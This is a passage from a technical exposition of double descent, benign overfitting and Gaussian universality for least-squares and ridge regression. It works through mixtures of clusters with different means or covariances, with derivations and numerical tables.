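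Hastie and colleagues prove an equivalent form of these formulas for inputs that are a fixed linear transformation of independent numbers. At finite n and p, the approximation error is with high probability at most a constant times n^(−1/7), and they expect the true order to be n^(−1/2). They assume that p/n stays away from 1, that the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive bounds, and that all moments of the independent numbers are bounded. To prove only the limit, they need bounded moments only of an order slightly above four.

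If β is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the curve looks much like the isotropic one. It looks very different when β lies along the high-variance directions. Hastie and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the response depends on d hidden variables and each of the p features is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature adds information about the same few variables, and the measurement noise averages out. For 20 hidden variables, 400 examples and a response with variance 1 and no noise of its own, the formulas give a test error of 0.051 with 800 features and 0.005 with 8,000. In this model, the risk keeps falling as features are added and ends far below that of predicting zero. In the isotropic model with its full signal, the risk keeps falling only when S is at most 1, and then it never drops below r².

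Bach uses the same equation to obtain a double-descent curve for one fixed problem, by fitting m random combinations of the original features and increasing m from zero to well past n. Below m = n, the variance is σ²m/(n − m). The bias is the product of a factor that falls as the combinations capture more of the signal and a factor, 1/(1 − m/n), that grows with m, so it can be U-shaped. In his simulations with 200 examples and 400 features, it is U-shaped when the eigenvalues of Σ decay like 1/j but not when they are all equal. Above m = n, bias and variance both decrease as m grows, and the risk approaches that of the minimum-norm fit on the original features.

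### Benign overfitting

A fit that reproduces noisy responses exactly can still predict almost as well as the true β, and the κ equation shows when this happens. Suppose n = 100 and only ten strong features, each with variance 1, affect the response. The model also contains many weak features with small variances.

| Number of weak features | Variance of each | κ | Variance of the fit | Bias of the fit |
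|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10.1σ² | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20σ² | 0.010r² |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.10σ² | 0.011r² |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01σ² | 0.84r² |

All four models have zero training error. In the third row, fitting the training data exactly adds almost nothing to the risk compared with ordinary least squares on the ten strong features alone, which has a variance of 0.11σ² but requires knowing which features are strong.

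The weak features absorb the noise. With 10,000 of them, the weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 10. The fit can match the noise in one response by moving the coefficients along the weak part of that input, which hardly affects its predictions on the other 99. A new input has almost no overlap with those directions, so the absorbed noise barely affects its prediction. The squared length of 10 has the same effect in the equations as a ridge penalty of 10/n = 0.1, and κ is close to 0.1. In the first row, there are too few weak features to absorb the noise this way. In the last row, the weak features have a total variance of 1,000, far more than the strong ones, and the fit attributes most of the signal to the weak features, which are unrelated to it.

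Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turn this into a general criterion with bounds at every sample size. Order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and define two effective ranks for those after the k-th:

r_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)²/Σ_{j>k} λⱼ².

Both count how many directions the tail contains, discounted for being unequal. If m eigenvalues remain and all are equal, both ranks are m. Let k* be the smallest k at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n. This separates the strong directions from the tail. If k* is itself comparable to n, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the variance is, up to constant factors,

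σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples, and n/R_{k*} is the error added by fitting the noise with the tail directions. The expression gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the second row of the table and 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 for the third, close to the values from the κ equation. The bias is small if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is small compared with n. Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero as n grows. Isotropic inputs cannot satisfy these conditions because r₀ equals p, and p would have to be both much smaller and much larger than n.

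These conditions pull against each other: the tail must be long and flat, and its sum must be small. For a fixed covariance with infinitely many features, Bartlett and colleagues find that hardly any spectrum manages both. Among eigenvalues of the form j^(−a) (ln(j + 1))^(−c), only a = 1 with c > 1 is benign. The κ formulas show what happens for a faster decay. With λⱼ = j^(−a) and a above 1, D/n tends to 1 − 1/a, which makes the variance

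V ≈ σ²(a − 1).

With a = 2, the absorbed noise adds about σ² to the test error, however many training examples there are. This added error vanishes only as a approaches 1. The theorems behind the formulas exclude eigenvalues that approach zero like this, but Bach reports that his simulations match the formulas for such spectra too.

Overfitting is benign under much broader conditions when the dimension is finite but very high. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add a small constant ε to each of the p eigenvalues, as if every feature had a little independent measurement noise. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small. They regard this as the generic case. Their proof requires the inputs to be linear transformations of vectors with independent components,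 and they note that the features of very wide neural networks, where the phenomenon first drew attention, don't have this form.

### Minimising other norms

The Euclidean norm is one way to choose among the interpolating solutions. Another is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours solutions with few non-zero entries. For isotropic Gaussian inputs the difference is large. Minimum Euclidean norm misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the signal, whereas minimum ℓ₁ norm has an excess risk of about

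σ²/log(p/n)

if sufficiently few entries of β are non-zero. Overfitting is therefore benign here without any decay in the eigenvalues, but only just. The expression is 0.22σ² with 100 features per example and still 0.11σ² with 10,000.

Wang and co-workers proved this rate in 2022, disproving a conjecture that the risk would not go to zero. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) rederives it geometrically. The columns of X and their negatives are the corners of a random polytope in n dimensions, and the smallest possible ℓ₁ norm of an interpolating solution is the factor by which that polytope must grow to touch the response vector y. The risk then follows from known facts about the shape of such polytopes. The paper also bounds how much a minimum-norm solution shrinks the true coefficients for a much wider class of norms.

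The new route matters because the earlier proofs rest on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which works only for Gaussian entries. The theorem replaces an optimisation involving a random matrix with an easier one involving random vectors. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) used it to extend the effective-rank conditions to arbitrary norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) identifies reliance on this theorem as the main obstacle to covering other inputs, and notes that the sharp bounds for non-Gaussian inputs apply only to ℓ_q norms with q between 1 and 2, isotropic inputs and Gaussian noise. Results for the Euclidean norm cover more inputs, because β̂ has an explicit formula and the proofs need only independent components with light enough tails.

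## Clusters with different means and the same covariance

The exact formulas so far apply to a single cluster of inputs centred at zero. The smallest change to this setting is a mixture whose clusters share one covariance Σ and one coefficient vector β but have different centres μ₁, …, μ_K, as when several laboratories measure the same genes on instruments with different offsets. For least squares, the centres do not move the peak. They can change the risk beyond the peak, but only if β has a component along at least one of them.

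### Why the peak stays at p = n

Split the data matrix into centres and noise,

X = C + Z.

Row i of C is the centre of the cluster that example i belongs to, and row i of Z is a draw from N(0, Σ). C has at most K distinct rows, so its rank is at most K. With two clusters and 2,000 examples, X is a Gaussian matrix plus a matrix of rank at most two.

Adding a matrix of low rank can shift singular values only a few places in their ordering. With the singular values in decreasing order,

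s_{j+K}(Z) ≤ s_j(X) ≤ s_{j−K}(Z)

whenever those positions exist. This property, interlacing, implies that the number of singular values above any level differs by at most K between X and Z. If K stays fixed while n grows, K is a vanishing fraction of the total, and for Σ = I the eigenvalues of Σ̂ still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, apart from a handful of outliers.

The upper bound implies that the centres can't remove the peak. At p = n = 1,000, the third-smallest singular value of a standard Gaussian matrix is typically below 0.2. With two clusters, the smallest singular value of X can't exceed that value, so its direction alone still adds more than 25σ² to the variance.

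The lower bound is less useful, because it allows up to K singular values of X to fall below the smallest one of Z, and a single new value near zero could create a peak elsewhere. The earlier identity Σⱼ 1/sⱼ² = Σᵢ 1/dᵢ² rules this out. Suppose Σ = I, p ≥ n, and the cluster assignments are fixed. The part of xᵢ perpendicular to all the other inputs is still a Gaussian vector in p − n + 1 dimensions, but its mean may now differ from zero. Shifting the mean away from zero makes the vector less likely to land near the origin, so the average of 1/dᵢ² can only go down. For p ≥ n + 2, the expected sum of the 1/sⱼ² is therefore at most n/(p − n − 1), its value for a single cluster at zero. The same argument applied to the columns gives at most p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2. At p = n − 1, n and n + 1, the average is still infinite, because the shifted vector has only one or two dimensions and still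 lands near the origin too often.

So the peak is at the same place at every finite size, not only in the limit. This agrees with *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023), which also derives the location of the peak from the smallest singular value. The argument requires the number of clusters K to be small compared with the number of examples n, because interlacing would hardly restrict the singular values if K grew in proportion to n.

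### Two clusters at μ and −μ

Let half the inputs come from N(μ, I) and half from N(−μ, I), and let m = ‖μ‖ be the distance of each centre from zero. Each input is xᵢ = tᵢμ + zᵢ, where tᵢ is +1 or −1 and zᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. The second-moment matrix is I + μμᵀ, so the inputs have variance 1 + m² along μ and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to μ.

Now compare this with one Gaussian that has the same second-moment matrix, N(0, I + μμᵀ). Its inputs also have the form tᵢμ + zᵢ, except that tᵢ is a standard Gaussian number instead of a sign. In both cases

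X = tμᵀ + Z,

where t is the vector of the n multipliers.

Least squares gives the same solution if we rotate the examples by multiplying both X and y by an orthogonal n × n matrix O, because ‖Oy − OXb‖ = ‖y − Xb‖ for every b. The rotated noise matrix OZ has the same distribution as Z, and the rotated response noise still has covariance σ²I. Since a rotation can point t in any direction, the expected risk depends on t only through its length. A vector of n signs has length √n, and a vector of n standard Gaussian numbers has a length within about 1/√(2n) of that in relative terms, or 1.6% for n = 2,000. The single Gaussian is therefore equivalent to the mixture with a slightly random m, and the two have the same risk in the proportional limit.

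The argument also works for unequal weights, since a vector of signs has length √n however many of them are negative. It extends to any fixed number of clusters with bounded centres and any common covariance Σ. The same rotation then shows that least squares has the same limiting risk as on data from a single Gaussian with covariance Σ + Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ. The argument does need a common covariance, because if the rows of Z had different covariances, rotating the examples would mix them and change the distribution of Z.

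The κ formulas now give the risk, with one eigenvalue of 1 + m² and all the others equal to 1. Below the threshold the bias is zero and the excess risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ), as without the centres. Above it, a single large eigenvalue is too little to change κ = γ − 1 or the variance σ²/(γ − 1), so the centres act only through the bias. For β along μ, the bias is

B = γ(γ − 1) r² (1 + m²)/(γ + m²)².

At γ = 2 and m² = 4 this is 0.28r², compared with 0.5r² for m = 0. On average, the fit recovers a fraction (1 + m²)/(γ + m²) of the coefficient along μ, which is 5/6 here and 1/2 for m = 0. The fraction is higher here because the clusters make the inputs vary more along μ.

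However, the bias doesn't always fall, because a new input also lies further out along μ, which magnifies any remaining error in that coefficient. The variance of the signal xᵀβ, which is the mean squared error of predicting zero for the signal, also grows from r² to r²(1 + m²).

| m² | Bias at γ = 2 | As a share of signal variance | Bias at γ = 10 | As a share of signal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
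| 0 | 0.50r² | 50% | 0.90r² | 90% |
| 1 | 0.44r² | 22% | 1.49r² | 74% |
| 4 | 0.28r² | 5.6% | 2.30r² | 46% |
| 16 | 0.10r² | 0.6% | 2.26r² | 13% |
| 100 | 0.02r² | 0.02% | 0.75r² | 0.7% |

As the clusters move apart, the fit always misses a smaller share of the signal. But the absolute bias is higher than with no clusters when γ is above 2 and m² is below γ(γ − 2). At γ = 10, for example, it stays higher until the centres are about nine standard deviations from zero.

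The second descent is therefore deeper for moderate γ. With r² = 5σ² and m² = 4, the lowest excess risk past the threshold is about 2.32σ², versus 3.47σ² for isotropic inputs, and both minima are near γ = 1.8. As γ grows further, the risk rises towards r²(1 + m²) = 25σ², compared with 5σ² for isotropic inputs.

For other directions of β, let a be the cosine of the angle between β and μ. Then

B = r² (1 − 1/γ) [1 − a² (1 − (1 + m²)/(1 + m²/γ)²)].

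Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, prove this formula for noiseless responses and a single Gaussian with one enlarged variance. They study a two-layer linear network, but training it by gradient descent from very small weights leads to the minimum-norm solution. Their simulations with 3,000 features match the formula closely. If β is perpendicular to μ, then a = 0 and the clusters have no effect on the limiting risk. The same is true if β points in a random direction, because a² is then about 1/p.

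### When the centres drop out

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, study more generally when a mixture gives the same training and test error as a single Gaussian. The responses depend on the inputs only through xᵀβ, possibly with noise or a conversion to a yes/no label. The fits minimise any convex loss plus a penalty, which includes least squares. The researchers find that, in the proportional limit, the centres have no effect on either error if three conditions hold.

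1. β is asymptotically uncorrelated with every centre: βᵀμₖ → 0 for all k.
2. β stays uncorrelated with the centres after the covariances have stretched the space: βᵀΣⱼ(λI + Σₖ vₖΣₖ)⁻¹μₗ → 0 for all clusters j and l. The vₖ are positive numbers that come from solving the same problem with all centres at zero.
3. Flipping the signs of response and prediction together leaves the loss unchanged, the rule that generates the responses has the same symmetry, and the penalty is a ridge penalty. Squared loss with Gaussian noise qualifies.

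The second condition is needed because perpendicular vectors may no longer be perpendicular after stretching. For example, with two features, β = (1, 1) and μ = (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if there is a single covariance with variances 4 and 1, and λ = v = 1, the expression in the second condition is 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3. If every covariance is the identity, the second condition follows from the first. A β with a random direction satisfies both.

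Under these conditions the errors are the same as if every cluster had mean zero. If the clusters also share a covariance Σ, setting their means to zero makes them identical, so the mixture has exactly the limiting errors of N(0, Σ) for every ratio γ and every noise level. If the penalty also tends to zero and the loss has a unique minimiser, the errors don't depend on Σ either and equal those of N(0, I). Least squares is in this regime below the threshold, where its variance is known not to depend on Σ. For classifiers, the result also implies that the amount of data at which a hyperplane can no longer separate the two labels is the same for the mixture as for one Gaussian.

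Pesce and colleagues also prove, under the same three conditions, that the training error of least squares below the threshold is σ²(1 − γ) for any centres and covariances. For a linear response, this is a textbook result that holds without those conditions, because fitting p coefficients to inputs of full rank removes p of the n dimensions of the noise from the residuals.

When β does correlate with the centres, the errors no longer match those for N(0, Σ). For two clusters at ±μ with identity covariance and a ridge penalty, each error is exactly the N(0, I) error multiplied by one minus a correction proportional to (βᵀμ)², for any β. In simulations with 500 features and 600 examples, as β turned from perpendicular to μ to parallel, the training error moved away from the N(0, I) value and followed the mixture formula. A small correlation was enough to produce a gap. As the penalty goes to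 zero, the gap closes for p < n, because unpenalised least squares then has no bias for the centres to change. For p > n, the gap remains.

### Which single Gaussian?

The failure that Pesce and colleagues describe may seem to contradict the worked case, where the mixture matched a single Gaussian for every β. The two comparisons use different Gaussians. Pesce and colleagues use N(0, Σ), which keeps the spread within each cluster and discards the centres. The worked case uses N(0, Σ + Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ), which converts the spread between centres into extra variance. For β along μ with γ = 2 and m² = 4, the noiseless risk is:

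| Data | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Mixture at ±μ | 0.28r² |
| One Gaussian, N(0, I + μμᵀ) | 0.28r² |
| One Gaussian, N(0, I) | 0.50r² |

As the penalty tends to zero, the mixture formula of Pesce and colleagues and the one-Gaussian formula of Watanabe and colleagues are algebraically identical if the extra variance along μ equals m². So for least squares with a fixed number of clusters and a common covariance, Gaussian universality always holds if the single Gaussian has the same second moments as the mixture. If the Gaussian leaves out the cluster centres, universality holds only if β is uncorrelated with the centres. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to other losses, because the rotation argument requires a loss that depends only on the length of the residual vector, as the squared loss does. Rotating the examples changes a logistic loss.

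The two results also differ in how firmly they are established. The general formulas of Pesce and colleagues, for any convex loss and any covariances, come from the replica method of statistical physics. This method replaces the minimisation with an integral over all coefficient vectors that concentrates on the minimiser. It needs the average logarithm of this integral, which is hard to compute, so it instead computes the average of the integral's s-th power for whole numbers s, treats the resulting formula as valid for all s, and lets s go to zero. No theorem justifies the last two steps in general. Pesce and colleagues give no full proof, but say that an existing proof for a closely related problem would carry over with small changes. For least squares with a common covariance, the lack of a full proof does not matter, because the rotation argument and the theorem of Hastie and colleagues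 together prove the same formula. The gap matters more for other losses and for clusters with different covariances.

Real clusters aren't Gaussian either. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) proves that, under technical conditions, they can be replaced by Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances. The main condition is that within each cluster the projection xᵀb is approximately Gaussian for the coefficient vectors b that the fit might produce. If b spreads its weight over many features, the central limit theorem usually ensures this, and Pesce and colleagues found good agreement for image data passed through a random layer. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) explains that the projection isn't Gaussian if the fitted coefficients line up with a direction in which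 the inputs are far from Gaussian, because there is then no averaging.

### One fit or one per cluster

Analysts who know which cluster each example came from often fit one model per cluster and average the predictions. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) compare this with fitting one model to the pooled data, for clusters that differ only in their means. They simulated 2,000 training examples, 1,000 from each of two clusters with identity covariance. β had length 1 and a random direction, σ² was 0.2, and the number of features ranged from 250 to 6,000. They ran each setting 100 times.

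The error of the pooled fit peaked near p = 2,000, where p equals the total number of examples. The averaged separate fits peaked near p = 1,000, because each of them sees only 1,000 examples. Each method has a single peak, so the clusters haven't added one to the pooled curve. The peak of the separate fits was about a quarter as high as the pooled peak, and the single-Gaussian formulas explain why. The grid came closest to the thresholds at 1,050 and 2,050 features:

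| Features | Pooled fit | Average of two separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 0.22 | 2.07 |
| 2,050 | 8.19 | 0.48 |

These excess risks are calculated for isotropic inputs. When each fit has 50 features more than its interpolation threshold, a fit to 1,000 examples has half the variance of a fit to 2,000. Averaging two independent 1,000-example fits halves the variance again.

Ramchandran and Mukherjee varied the angle between the two centres (30°, 60° and 90°) and the length of the second one (1, 5 and 10). The differences between the curves were smaller than the 95% confidence intervals at almost every p. They also got identical results when they ignored the clusters and split the examples into two random halves, so only the number of examples in each fit mattered.

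Outside the region between the two peaks, splitting rarely helps. Below p = 1,000, the separate fits have (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ) times the excess risk of the pooled fit, where γ is p/2,000, which is 1.5 times at 500 features. Well past both peaks, the two methods perform similarly, with the pooled fit about 2% ahead at 6,000 features according to their formula. When they tuned a ridge penalty for every fit, both peaks disappeared and the averaged fits had between 1.06 and 1.62 times the pooled error at every p.

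The experiment was unlikely to show a large effect of the centres. They pointed in random directions, so β was nearly perpendicular to them in every run. The reported results are the same for fixed vectors β, but even a fixed β is nearly perpendicular to random centres. The test inputs also came from N(0, I) rather than the mixture, so they had no extra spread along the centres to magnify errors in those directions.

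Their own theorem shows what an aligned β would do. The centres never enter the limiting variance. For a fixed β, they enter the bias through a correction of rank at most K. For clusters at ±μ and β along μ, the bias on N(0, I) test inputs works out as

r² (γ − 1)/(γ + m²).

At γ = 2 and m² = 4, the bias on N(0, I) test inputs is 0.17r², a third of its value without the centres. On test inputs from the mixture itself it is 0.28r², because those inputs vary more along μ. If the centres are ten standard deviations from zero (m² = 100), the largest distance in the simulations, the bias on N(0, I) inputs falls to 0.01r². Clusters that are far apart can therefore remove nearly all the bias above the threshold, while the variance and its peak at p = n stay the same.

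## Clusters with different covariances

The rotation argument that reduced a mixture to a single Gaussian fails when the clusters have different covariances. To isolate the effect of the covariances, we put every centre at zero and use the same β for all clusters. Given the cluster labels, the rows of X are then independent Gaussian vectors, each with the covariance of its cluster. If all the covariances are positive definite, the peak stays at p = n, but the variance on both sides of it can be several times what it is for a single Gaussian with the same second-moment matrix.

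### The variance profile and the Dyson equation

Suppose first that the features are independent within each cluster, so every cluster covariance is diagonal. The inputs are then described completely by an n × p table, the variance profile, whose entry in row i and column j is the variance of feature j in the cluster of example i. Examples from the same cluster have identical rows, so we write Γₖⱼ for the variance of feature j in cluster k. This case also covers Gaussian clusters whose covariances share their eigenvectors, because rotating the features onto those eigenvectors makes them independent and preserves lengths.

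For a single Gaussian, one number κ determined the limiting risk. That simplification relied on qᵢ, the strength with which example i pulls the fit towards itself, being nearly the same for every example. In a mixture, an example from a high-variance cluster is longer and pulls harder. Examples from the same cluster still have nearly equal pulls, which leaves one unknown qₖ per cluster. Let tⱼ be the limiting value of the j-th diagonal entry of (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, which is large when the data contain little information about coefficient j. Then

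qₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ Γₖⱼ tⱼ,

1/tⱼ = λ + Σₖ πₖ Γₖⱼ/(1 + qₖ).

In the second equation, each cluster contributes information about feature j in proportion to its variance there, discounted by 1 + qₖ because part of a strongly pulling example goes into fitting its own noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives p equations for the tⱼ, known as the Dyson equation. Hachem, Loubaton and Najim proved in 2007 that its solution gives the limiting eigenvalue distribution of Σ̂. If every variance is 1, all the tⱼ are equal and the system shrinks to

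1/t = λ + 1/(1 + γt),

which is the equation for the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Other profiles rarely allow a solution in closed form, but iterating the equations on a computer is quick, since K clusters have only K unknown pulls however large p is.

### Clusters that differ only in scale

The problem can be solved by hand when cluster k has covariance s²I, where s² differs between clusters and averages 1 over the examples. (From here on, s is the scale of a cluster, not a singular value.) The second-moment matrix is then the identity, so the single Gaussian with the same second moments is N(0, I). The data matrix is a standard Gaussian matrix with row i multiplied by sᵢ, the scale of its cluster.

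Above the threshold, the Dyson equation isn't even needed. Multiplying a row by a positive number leaves the row space unchanged, so the bias is still r²(1 − 1/γ). The variance does change. It is still σ² times the sum of the 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs. Rescaling the other inputs doesn't affect their span, and rescaling xᵢ multiplies dᵢ by sᵢ. Each 1/dᵢ² therefore gains a factor 1/sᵢ², and the variance tends to

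V = σ² E[1/s²]/(γ − 1).

If s² doesn't average 1, there is a further factor E[s²], because the test inputs are rescaled too.

Below the threshold, set λ = 0 in the Dyson equation. All the tⱼ equal a common value v, which solves

1 = E[s²v/(1 + γs²v)],

and the variance is V = σ²γv. For s² = 1, this gives v = 1/(1 − γ) and the familiar σ²γ/(1 − γ).

Now let s² be 1.9 or 0.1 with equal odds. At γ = 0.5 the equation reduces to 0.095v² = 2, so v ≈ 4.59 and the variance is about 2.29σ². Other ratios give:

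| γ | Variance, one Gaussian | Variance, scale mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11σ² | 0.12σ² |
| 0.25 | 0.33σ² | 0.44σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 2.29σ² |
| 0.9 | 9.0σ² | 43σ² |
| 1.1 | 10σ² | 53σ² |
| 2 | 1.00σ² | 5.26σ² |
| 10 | 0.11σ² | 0.58σ² |

With many examples per feature, the variance from label noise is almost the same for the mixture as for a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance. As the number of examples per feature falls, the ratio of the two variances rises to E[1/s²] ≈ 5.26 at the interpolation threshold, and it stays at that value when there are more features than examples.

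The peak itself doesn't move. Write w = γv, so that V = σ²w, and the equation below the threshold becomes

γ = E[s²w/(1 + s²w)].

The right-hand side increases steadily from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0 to infinity. The variance therefore rises steadily with γ and diverges only as γ reaches 1, whatever positive values s² takes. Unequal scales never reduce the variance, above the threshold because E[1/s²] is at least 1 whenever s² averages 1, and below it because s²w/(1 + s²w) is concave in s².

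Gaussian universality therefore fails here, although the clusters share their centre, eigenvectors and β. No single Gaussian can match the mixture's variance of 2.29σ² at γ = 0.5, because below the threshold the variance for single-Gaussian data is σ²γ/(1 − γ) regardless of the covariance, which gives σ² at this γ.

Above the threshold, the low-variance examples cause 95% of the estimator's variance, though they make up only half the data, because their inputs are about a third as long as they would be under N(0, I) and their responses are just as noisy. The risk is given by the single-Gaussian formula with the noise variance multiplied by 5.26, so it has a minimum past the peak only if the signal-to-noise ratio S exceeds 5.26, compared with 1 for a single Gaussian. For S = 25, the lowest excess risk past the peak is 17.7σ², compared with 9σ² for a single Gaussian.

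Discarding the low-variance examples can even reduce the excess risk. With p = 2n and S = 5, fitting all the data gives a bias of 2.5σ² and a variance of 5.26σ², for an excess risk of 7.8σ², which is worse than the 5σ² from always predicting zero. Fitting only the high-variance half raises the bias to 3.75σ² but cuts the variance to 0.18σ², for a total of 3.9σ². Giving the low-variance examples less weight in the loss wouldn't have the same effect, because a fit that reproduces every response exactly is the same for all positive weights.

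The mixture also makes generalised cross-validation, a common estimate of test error, inaccurate. For least squares below the threshold, this method divides the training error by (1 − p/n)². At γ = 0.5 the training error is 0.5σ², so the estimate is 2σ², while the true test error, including noise, is 3.29σ². The formula assumes that every example has the same influence q on the fit, but here q is 4.36 for the high-variance examples and 0.23 for the others. Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits without each example in turn, remains accurate. Its errors on the left-out examples have mean square σ²(1 + q), which is 5.36σ² and 1.23σ² for the two clusters and averages to 3.29σ².

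In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) study a more general model that covers this case. Their data matrix is X = K^{1/2}ZΣ^{1/2}, where Z has independent standard Gaussian entries, Σ is the covariance of the features and K describes how the examples relate to one another, such as successive days in a climate record. A diagonal K makes the examples independent with different scales, so a cluster with scale s has covariance s²Σ. They find that without a ridge penalty, K has no effect on how much of the signal the fit recovers. Rescaling the rows of X doesn't change its row space for any Σ, so the bias is the same as for N(0, Σ) data. By the same reasoning as before, the variance above the threshold is E[1/s²] times as large.

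Atanasov and colleagues also let the noise have its own covariance across examples. If the noise in each response is scaled by the same factor as its input, each training equation xᵢᵀb = yᵢ is a multiple of the corresponding equation for N(0, Σ) data. The interpolating solution is then identical, so the penalty for mixing scales disappears above the threshold. In this matched case, they can correct generalised cross-validation so that it is exact in the limit. When the noise and the inputs have different covariances across examples, as in the scale mixture with constant noise, they find an obstacle to any such correction.

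### Clusters with different shapes

One cluster can also vary more than another along some features and less along others. Bigot, Dabo and Male (2025), in *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data*, derive the limiting risk for an arbitrary variance profile. Their main application is data resembling a Gaussian mixture. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian, but the features must be independent within each cluster, with bounded variances and a finite moment of some order above four. The coefficients are random, each with mean zero and variance r²/p, so the result describes the average over all directions of β.

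Let mⱼ be the variance of feature j averaged over the clusters, and suppose that the test inputs come from the same mixture. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the risk below the threshold is pure variance,

V = (σ²/n) Σⱼ mⱼtⱼ,

with tⱼ from the Dyson equation at λ = 0. Above the threshold, some of the tⱼ grow without bound as λ shrinks, so the formulas use another quantity κⱼ, defined by

λtⱼ = κⱼ/(mⱼ + κⱼ).

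In the limit, the left-hand side is the share of coefficient j that the fit misses on average. The risk is then the sum of

B = (r²/p) Σⱼ mⱼκⱼ/(mⱼ + κⱼ),

V = (σ²/n) Σⱼ κⱼ′ mⱼ²/(mⱼ + κⱼ)²,

where κⱼ′ is the rate at which κⱼ grows when a small penalty is added. These have the same form as the single-Gaussian formulas, except that every feature now has its own κⱼ. A feature that varies mainly within a few clusters effectively faces a different amount of shrinkage from one that varies equally in all of them.

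The ridgeless formulas also assume that every variance in the profile stays above a fixed positive number and that p/n stays a fixed distance away from 1. Together, these assumptions keep the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ̂ away from zero. The formulas therefore describe the curve on either side of the peak, but not the peak itself.

Bigot and colleagues also identify a class of mixtures that reproduces the isotropic single-Gaussian curve exactly. In these mixtures, the variances average 1 along every row of the profile (one example) and down every column (one feature). They call such profiles quasi doubly stochastic. The proof sets all the tⱼ equal to a common t. Every example then has pull γt because its variances add up to p, and the Dyson equation for every feature becomes the Marchenko–Pastur equation because the variances in each column average 1.

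For example, suppose half the examples have variance 1.9 on the first half of the features and 0.1 on the second half, and the other examples have the reverse. Each cluster is now very far from isotropic, yet the variance is σ² at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, just as for N(0, I). In the scale mixture, where each example has either 1.9 or 0.1 on all its features, the variance was 2.29σ² at γ = 0.5 and 5.26σ² at γ = 2. Strong differences between clusters don't increase the variance if they balance out in this way.

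In simulations with n = 100 and r = σ = 1, the formulas closely match the measured risk for every profile that Bigot and colleagues try, including one whose entries come from the pixels of a photograph of Berlin. Their random inputs follow a skewed Pareto distribution with only five finite moments, and Gaussian inputs give the same results. For all the profiles they plot, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ̂ reaches its minimum near p = n. Profiles that mix ordinary variances with extremely small ones produce additional humps in the risk.

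The same approach works for a simple neural network. In *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, Dabo and Bigot (2025) pass the inputs through a layer of m fixed random weight vectors and a nonlinear activation, and fit only the m output coefficients, with a ridge penalty. The true response is still linear in the original inputs. Their proof replaces the nonlinear outputs with a linear function of the inputs plus an independent random term, then derives a deterministic equivalent that depends only on the variance profiles of the training and test data.

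To test the formula, they build a ten-cluster mixture from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each cluster represents one digit, and its inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with the variances of that digit's 784 pixels. With 300 training examples and a cubic activation function, the simulated test error closely follows the formula as m/n goes from 0.03 to 3. The error peaks near m = n, and the peak gets sharper as the penalty shrinks. Even with ten different covariances, the peak depends on the number of fitted coefficients and not on the input dimension, which stays at 784 throughout.

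### One peak for positive-definite covariances

The scale mixture has a single peak whatever the scales. Huang and colleagues prove a more general result. If all the covariances are positive definite and share their eigenvectors, the variance diverges only at γ = 1, however much the clusters differ. Using a rescaled form of the Dyson equation, they show that where peaks can occur depends only on which entries of the variance profile are zero. If none are zero, a peak can occur only at p = n. If some clusters have no variance in some directions, there can be peaks elsewhere.

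Their theorem covers a ridge penalty that shrinks slowly to zero as n grows, and they expect but do not prove the same limit for a penalty of exactly zero. The theorem holds for a fixed β, whereas Bigot and colleagues average over random ones. However, it requires the signal to be concentrated on relatively few of the shared eigenvectors, with the sum of the absolute coefficients below n^(1/4). A signal of fixed length spread evenly over all p directions has a sum of order √p, so the theorem does not cover it, although Huang and colleagues use that signal in their simulations. This restriction affects the formula for the bias but not the location of the peak, since the bias is bounded for every β of fixed length.

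Real clusters rarely share their eigenvectors. Records pooled from several hospitals, for instance, may have a different correlation structure at each site. No rotation then makes the features independent in all clusters at once, so there is no variance profile. There is still one pull per cluster, and the equations become

qₖ = (1/n) tr[Σₖ(λI + Σₗ πₗΣₗ/(1 + qₗ))⁻¹].

Louart and Couillet proved in 2021 that a system equivalent to this one describes the eigenvalues of Σ̂ for λ > 0. Their result doesn't cover the limit as λ goes to zero, so Huang and colleagues can't use it to deduce where the variance diverges. They conjecture that the only peak is still at γ = 1, provided that the eigenvalues of all the covariances stay between two positive bounds.

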